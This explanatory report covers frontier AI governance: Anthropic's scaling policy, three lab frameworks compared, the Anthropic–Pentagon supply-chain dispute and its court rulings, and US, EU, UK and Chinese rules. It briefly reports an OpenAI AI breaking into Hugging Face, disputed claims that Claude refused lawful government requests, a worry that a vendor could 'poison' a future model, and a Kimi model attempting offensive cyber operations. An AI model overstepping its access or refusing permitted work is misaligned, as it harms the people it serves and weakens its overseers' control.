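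According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the later rewrite, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised a pause in development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a lab that stopped alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. The new policy is more realistic about competition, but it makes the strongest protections depend on what rivals do.

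Anthropic has already had to apply the new version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in a document on November 10, 2026 that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. This rule makes sense because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind them is over. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test results, and Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or when it expected the acceleration.

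The threshold did not force Anthropic to stop anything. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement. The pause on general releases later that month was voluntary.

It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold of this kind. In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

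Outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model beyond the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must then receive a nearly complete copy and publish comments. This rule concerns individual models, so it is unclear whether it applies when Anthropic has met the threshold only through its expectations for future models.

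### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, lists "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to catch a model before it reaches one. Both companies revise these documents regularly, so some details may have changed since.

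| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades human control |
| Highest threshold for AI research | Progress doubles in speed, or AI can replace all the company's researchers | Progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months, or AI becomes a superhuman researcher | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
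| What follows | Planned safeguards and a Risk Report | At "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a written case that release is safe |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
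| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting the Trust | Management, on the advice of the same safety group and under the board's supervision | Google |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some cases | Optional | Optional |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research differ a great deal. A lab whose progress had tripled in speed would be well past Anthropic's threshold but could still be short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's framework required a halt at that level, while Anthropic's does not require one at its threshold. But OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it first acknowledged the change publicly and concluded that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

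Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026. Some changes loosened the policy and others strengthened it (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, eight days before first putting a security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, which lets critics see what has changed but gives them no chance to prevent it.

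None of the three frameworks gives outsiders the power to enforce it. Anthropic must hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports and may report violations anonymously. They are probably better placed than any outsider to notice a problem, but they can only report it. Outside enforcement has to come from the law, such as California's requirement that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's case for safety is adequate.

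### Who can overrule management

A company's legal form determines who can overrule its managers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors, but the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025,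 the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Google DeepMind has no comparable body above it. It belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

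## The state as customer: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its models. When the company refused, the government declared it a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### How the military came to use Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began to use Claude in November 2024. They reached it through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the armed forces, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon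 agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size.

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work. The Pentagon could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. The contract barred it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

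### The deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". For three months, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the official who also oversees DARPA. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two.

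Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it.

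Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

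### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, within the legal limits on military force set by Congress and the courts. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in those decisions without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it, and he made the same objection to the appeals court in a brief for the Pentagon.

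The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse lawful requests even under a contract that allowed all lawful uses, because Anthropic trains some of its values into the model. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. "Mass surveillance" is also a vague term, and a commander cannot stop to debate its meaning during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

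This worry became more concrete in January, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the part Anthropic's technology played. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A developer usually knows its model's failures better than any customer does, so the warning deserved some weight. He also wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may legally collect far more data than its staff could ever read, and a model removes that limit.

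Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that the company wanted a veto, since a customer who can leave is not subject to one. It is less help to a commander who depends on Claude until the move is complete. Better models may weaken Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons by making those weapons more reliable, but they will not weaken its argument about mass surveillance, which they will make easier.

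### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 of title 10, the older law, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section before Lin in San Francisco, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

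On March 26, Lin suspended the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during "an active military conflict", and considered the possible financial harm to one company less important. Each court's final ruling matched its earlier decision.

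| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
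| Bad intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Harmless, because notice followed |

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as slipping malicious code into a system, which would not cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found the Pentagon's evidence weak. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But a model does not change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. The government's lawyers eventually dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

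The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not explain this. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead while he was negotiating the contract, and he dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

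Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier.

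### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, which the majority read as requiring no ill will. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the key sentence, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, Anthropic does what the act describes because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The company's assurance that it had no remote "kill switch" did not persuade the majority, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military cannot keep using an old version for ever.

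The 2018 act also requires the Pentagon to prefer milder measures if they are reasonably available. The majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. It also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's reply in June.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech, which is based on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. Hegseth acted only after the company refused his terms.

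Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in the act must mean something hostile and deceptive, because it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not address the free speech question because she thought the act did not authorise the designation.

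The difference in wording explains some of the conflict between the courts. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The disagreement about motive is harder to explain. Anthropic's advocacy long predated February 2026, as the majority noted, but so did its two limits, which the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year. A new demand and a public dispute then came within weeks of each other, so the order of events cannot establish which of them provoked the punishment.

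The scope of each measure is better evidence of motive. A wish to avoid unreliable software in battle could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why military suppliers could not do unrelated business with Anthropic. Those wider measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, so both courts could be roughly right about the measures they judged.

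### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. The San Francisco ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*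 (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The September ruling already affects other companies. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that under the ruling a safeguard against foreign spying could be used to coerce suppliers.

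### A customer with the powers of a state

The Pentagon wanted control over a product that it used. It did not ask whether Claude was safe to release to the public, what Anthropic was training next or how well the company protected its weights. This was customer's control, and it falls short of oversight on most of the four conditions:

- The Pentagon was not independent. It wanted to use Claude with fewer limits, and the official who assessed the risk was also the one negotiating for that outcome.
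- It could test the models it received, but the tests concerned its own uses and gave it no view of Anthropic's other work.
- It could stop buying Claude and make its contractors do the same. It could not use these laws to halt training or a release, and Anthropic announced its Mythos model five weeks after the designations. (The government has stronger tools, and an export order in June 2026 ended in the shutdown of two models.)
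- The Pentagon did have to answer to the courts. But they reviewed how it had treated a supplier, and nobody asked them to decide whether Claude was safe.

When the Pentagon's bargaining as a buyer failed, the government punished Anthropic in ways an ordinary customer could not have. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue, so the threat to cancel it would hardly have troubled the company. But Anthropic estimated that the designation and the restrictions on its business partners could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Lin held that the government had imposed these measures as a sovereign, not as a party to a contract.

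Anthropic's limits did not amount to oversight of the military either, because the company could not check whether the Pentagon kept to them. It also could not stop the Pentagon from turning to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater". Under either company's terms, the public would have had to trust the military to apply the limits to itself.

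The dispute also makes it harder for the same government to supervise the labs. Supervisors need developers to admit what their models cannot do safely, as Amodei did when he warned about autonomous weapons. In his memo, Michael then treated Anthropic's public statements, and its question about a military operation, as evidence against the company. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage "professional debate" about the risks. A lab with alarming findings might report them only to an agency it trusted to keep them from the Pentagon.

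It is not obvious which agency that would be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is supposed to be independent, turned down a request to use Claude the day after Trump's order. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products in early March. Dropping a company's software is much less serious than distorting a safety finding about it, and Lin's order describes no case of such distortion. Still, an agency supervising the labs would need legal protection from presidential orders, which being outside the Pentagon would not by itself provide.

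## Rules for private developers

The US government has given the lead role in examining new AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, but labs don't have to cooperate with it. California, the European Union and China have rules for frontier labs that carry penalties, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

### The June 2026 executive order

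*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mostly with cyberattacks. Federal agencies must strengthen their networks, and a new clearinghouse is meant to help companies and the government find and repair software flaws. The part on frontier models is also meant to protect against cyberattacks. If banks, hospitals and power companies can use a new model before criminals can, they have time to fix the weaknesses it would expose.

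The order sets out a procedure:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model passes, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
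4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and a developer that ignores the procedure faces no penalty. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out blocking a model, because Congress could still create a licence and agencies keep the powers that other laws give them, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic the same month. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so an outsider could not use it to sue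 if the government tested a dangerous model badly or not at all.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers in a "voluntary framework". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the White House said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House did not publish the framework, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. An official said the government does not "broadcast" everything unclassified. Staff went through the framework with companies the next day, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it.

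The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and their use is logged. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers then examine something close to the finished product, but by that point the lab may have used the model internally for months and will resent any delay.

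The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a company can restrict a closed model if it proves dangerous after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. American open models should not be exempt merely because, as the White House could argue, Chinese companies make many of the best open models and would not submit them.

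The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on September 10. Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn from them what worries the NSA. The reason for keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret is less clear, since the chosen companies get a head start with a powerful product. Smaller labs also cannot tell whether the framework will cover their next model.

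The NSA's role is just as hard to judge from outside. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The agency also has a conflict of interest. Its work includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous.

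### The September commitment

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will also work with an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

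Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, but he announced no penalty for breaking it. A company would probably be caught if it never hired an auditor, but might not be if it hired a lenient one. According to the text, though, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

### What CAISI can and cannot do

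CAISI, the testing unit at the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, looks at a wider range of dangers than the June order does. Under its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples. The unit was renamed CAISSI after a September 29 order that, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

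In May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, testers can examine a model before and after its release. By that month they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and someone may eventually find a way round the refusal. The testers can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join them.

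This is better access than most outsiders get, but it covers only what each lab agrees to show. The announcement mentions no right to inspect a lab's training process, internal records or internal use of models. CAISI also cannot make anyone act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it. If its testers found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, they could warn the lab and other officials, but they could not delay the release.

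Publicity might have made up for some of this weakness, but in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the unit publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had shown businesses which security flaws to avoid (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

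The pause was not complete. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites a joint British and American evaluation, published in July, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST also lists a mid-June assessment of GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai. The developers named in the May agreements are American, so the public seems to learn least about the models to which CAISI has the best access.

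CAISI's independence is doubtful as well. According to Transformer, the White House removed one director in April after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the unit still had no permanent head and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some hope this will bring CAISI more influence and money, while others fear that politics will change its findings. CAISI's mandate, which predates this arrangement, also tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it must defend the companies whose products it tests.

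### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the act's computing threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must follow their published safety frameworks and review them every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers that exceed only the computing threshold publish a shorter report. Both groups must report serious incidents.

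No official inspects the models. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot run its own tests, so the state depends heavily on employees who notice that something is wrong. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to report internally.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. That is little for a large lab. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A large lab would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit and the internal documents it might reveal.

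Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties, but they may be able to use the act in other lawsuits. After OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, plaintiffs in a class action accused OpenAI of violating a computer-fraud law. According to Duball, they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. If a court agrees, the damages could matter much more than the act's penalties.

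New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act drops the ban on release, cuts the penalties and follows California's law closely.

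| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
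| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's main addition is a new office that can make further rules but will not be able to stop a model's release. Large developers must file statements with the office and help fund it. A specialised office may come to understand developers better than an emergency agency that also handles floods and wildfires.

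### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state AI laws, a step known as preemption, but has so far failed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. An attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

Trump then tried to pressure the states directly with an order in December 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order was meant to protect innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" under varying state laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the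 order's effect depends on judges and on states giving in. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation. A bipartisan draft followed, but its preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and, according to Transformer, all but ended its chances in this Congress.

Companies reasonably object to following fifty different rulebooks, but the objection is weaker for frontier models because New York copied most of California's definitions. A federal law could replace both states' rules with stronger ones, but preempting them without new federal rules would leave the labs with only the voluntary arrangements in Washington. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse.

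### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must document how they built and tested the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

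Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce any serious risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

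The act says little about how to do this, so independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice* (2025), which was finalized on July 10. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. The code requires them to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each model, they must send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health.

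Most of the leading American labs signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it has to show the European Commission in some other way that it does.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. After four months, it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use these powers, especially against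 American companies, whose government objects to European regulation.

The text of the act itself has gaps. It does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. A lab could also train a dangerous model and keep it for its own research without putting it on the European market. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to assess risks during development, but the Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawal from the market, would have little effect on a model that was never placed there.

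### Britain

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry. It tests models by agreement with the labs, studies safeguards and loss of control, and advises the rest of the government. AISI is the closest real counterpart to the invented institute that has full access but no power to block anything, although labs can refuse to show AISI a model without penalty.

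AISI nevertheless seems to have more effect on the labs than CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to British regulators' work, so its findings can reach officials with legal powers.

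Its influence could fade if labs stopped cooperating. Labs have good reasons to cooperate for now, since they get skilled testing and can advertise the results. Those reasons would be weakest for a model that a lab expected to fail the tests.

### China

China comes closest to licensing, but mainly to control the content AI produces. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow the Interim Measures for generative AI services. If the service could influence public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could, the company must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for approval before launching.

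A national standard explains what the assessment should contain and lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The company tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is not supposed to answer. Officials also try the service. They can order changes or suspend it, and other laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines.

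These tests mostly check what a model says to ordinary users and are much less suited to finding out whether an agent would break into a computer. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the evaluation that Khanna quotes. One model is weak evidence about a whole system of regulation, but the result is consistent with the rules' emphasis on what models say. The Interim Measures also exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

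The Chinese government has begun to discuss more extreme dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no specific duties for frontier developers. The regulator can stop a company, but no independent court or legislature can make it explain why it acted or failed to act.

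### How the arrangements compare

Weak verification is common elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most had relatively strong institutions but weaker testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which California and the EU now require.

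The EU comes closest to meeting all four conditions of oversight. The scores below cover the formal arrangements and, where there is evidence, how they work in practice.

| Arrangement | Independent of the project | Can see inside it | Can make it change course | Answers to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Partly: the NSA has its own uses for hacking tools | Partly: up to 30 days, if the lab agrees | No | Weakly: secret tests, unpublished framework |
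| September commitment | Weakly: each company works with its own auditor | Unclear: depends on the auditor | No | No public arrangement yet |
| CAISI's agreements | Partly: no stake in the labs' profits, but close to the White House and told to defend the industry abroad | Partly: good access to models, if the lab agrees | No | Weakly: Congress can ask questions, but few results are public |
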